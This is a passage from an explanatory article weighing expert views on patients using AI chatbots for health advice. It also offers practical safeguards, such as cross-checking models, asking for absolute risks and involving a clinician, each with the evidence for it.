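Laura Adams, an adviser to the US National Academy of Medicine, argues in Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they've asked AI* that a chatbot is "better than nothing" for people without a doctor. This is plausible for understanding a test result or a diagnosis. It is less certain for decisions, because the Oxford participants chose the level of care just as well with their usual sources as with a chatbot. Someone on a treatment that works would be better off with no advice than with bad advice to stop it.

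### Arguments for and against

Adam Rodman, a doctor at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who studies AI, is one of the strongest supporters of patients using chatbots. He told Scientific American that language models are "the best tool for patient empowerment ever invented", as long as people use them appropriately, which he called "a big caveat". He discourages people from using them to decide whether something is an emergency. He thinks the best times to use them are just before and just after seeing a doctor.

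The evidence supports Rodman's advice on timing better than it supports his superlative claim. Patients in Google's trial felt better prepared with the structured chatbot, but no trial has shown that such preparation leads to better treatment choices. It is hard to dispute Rodman's other remark to Riddle, that "there are no downsides to better understanding your health", but patients can't always tell whether they understand it better, and Joe Riley was sure that he did when he put off his leukaemia treatment.

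Robert Wachter, the San Francisco doctor who scored ChatGPT's answers for The Washington Post, also encourages patients to use chatbots, and says the advice beats what they would get from a "second cousin". But he told Scientific American that he may have to spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what a chatbot recommended. George Sledge, a breast cancer specialist, has had a better experience. In *AI Empowers Patients to Navigate Cancer Care*, from the American Association for Cancer Research, he says that patients now arrive with fairly sophisticated analyses of how doctors should treat them. The analyses are not always correct, but he finds the patients much better educated than before.

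Critics such as Joe Riley's son Ben object that chatbots have an authority they haven't earned. Caroline Chung, MD Anderson's chief data officer, says a "beautifully phrased definitive answer" makes people feel they can trust it. Shekar's results support her, since people found accurate and less accurate answers equally clear. Doctors can also sound too confident, but patients can at least find out about a doctor's training and experience.

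MD Anderson, a large cancer centre in Texas, takes a position between these two. It recommends AI as a starting point for research but not as the only source, and compares its answers to advice from a stranger, which may be worth considering but needs checking.

Supporters and critics mostly agree that chatbots make mistakes and that patients should involve a doctor. They disagree more about what ordinary people will do in practice. Rodman's claim depends on people using chatbots well, and the trials suggest that many won't without help. Cait DesRoches, who runs a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, told Scientific American that nobody really knows how well chatbots work for average patients. She still thinks people should use them, as long as they are aware of the limits.

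### Practical safeguards

Each of these safeguards targets a different error. Researchers have tested some of them on models, but there is much less evidence that patients who use them make better decisions.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the opposite question | A conclusion that depends on the wording | Tests on models show that opposite wording can change the answer |
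| Repeat the question in a new conversation | Random variation between answers | Tests on models show that this is common |
| Ask a second model | A mistake that only one model makes | Recommended |
| Ask for the certainty of the evidence | Too much weight on weak studies | Tests on models had poor results when the model did the grading |
| Ask for absolute risks | A small benefit that sounds large | Recommended |
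| Open the cited passage | A misreported study | Coaching people to check sources didn't significantly help in one trial |
| Have the chatbot ask the questions | Missing facts about the patient | Partly tested with patients, in Google's trial |
| Take the result to a clinician | Advice that doesn't fit the patient, and mistakes that only an expert would notice | Trials tested preparation for appointments, not the decisions that followed |

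**Opposite and repeated questions.** A patient could ask whether a treatment works in two new conversations and whether it fails in two more. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, all four answers will reach the same conclusion only about 41% of the time. If one answer differs, she has reason to find out which study or assumption made it different.

Schoening, who used AI to understand her husband's back problem, asked both ChatGPT and Claude about his scan. Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two chatbots each get 20 of the same 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 68 questions and be wrong on 4 of those, or 6%. If the second chatbot repeats half of the first one's mistakes, they will agree on 80 and be wrong on 10, or 12.5%. Models learn from much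 of the same text, so the second case may be more realistic.

**Certainty ratings.** Asking a chatbot for a certainty rating that human reviewers have published is safer than asking for its own. MD Anderson suggests a simpler version, asking whether the information agrees with leading cancer organisations' guidelines.

The patient should ask for absolute risks, meaning how many out of 100 people like her would benefit and how many would be harmed over the same period. For example, a drug might prevent 4 heart attacks per 100 people over ten years and cause serious bleeding in 1 person per 100 each year. Over ten years, about 10 people per 100 would have a serious bleed, so comparing 4 with 1 makes the drug seem more worthwhile than it is.

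MD Anderson recommends using only tools that give sources, and opening the links. Opening them will catch an invented reference but not every misreported result. Participants in Bink's trial had to find and judge whole web pages. Checking one exact quotation is easier and might work better, but the trial didn't test it.

Rodman suggests telling a chatbot to act as a doctor, so that it collects information the way a doctor would. In Google's trial, one version of the chatbot began by asking about the patient's situation. Doctors judged that its questions and summaries fitted the patient in 98.9% of the conversations they rated, compared with 90.4% for the minimal version. The version that asked first also had other instructions, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. A patient considering embryo testing could write: "Before you answer, ask me for every fact that could change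 your advice."

In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, 90 of 115 patients and relatives had not discussed information from AI with a health professional. For those who do, a long AI report could use up the whole appointment. Schoening used ChatGPT to turn her husband's records and her own notes into a one-page summary for his doctors, and ranked her questions by importance in case time ran out. For a treatment decision, a similar page could give the chatbot's main claim, the passage it relies on, and the question "Does this apply to me?"
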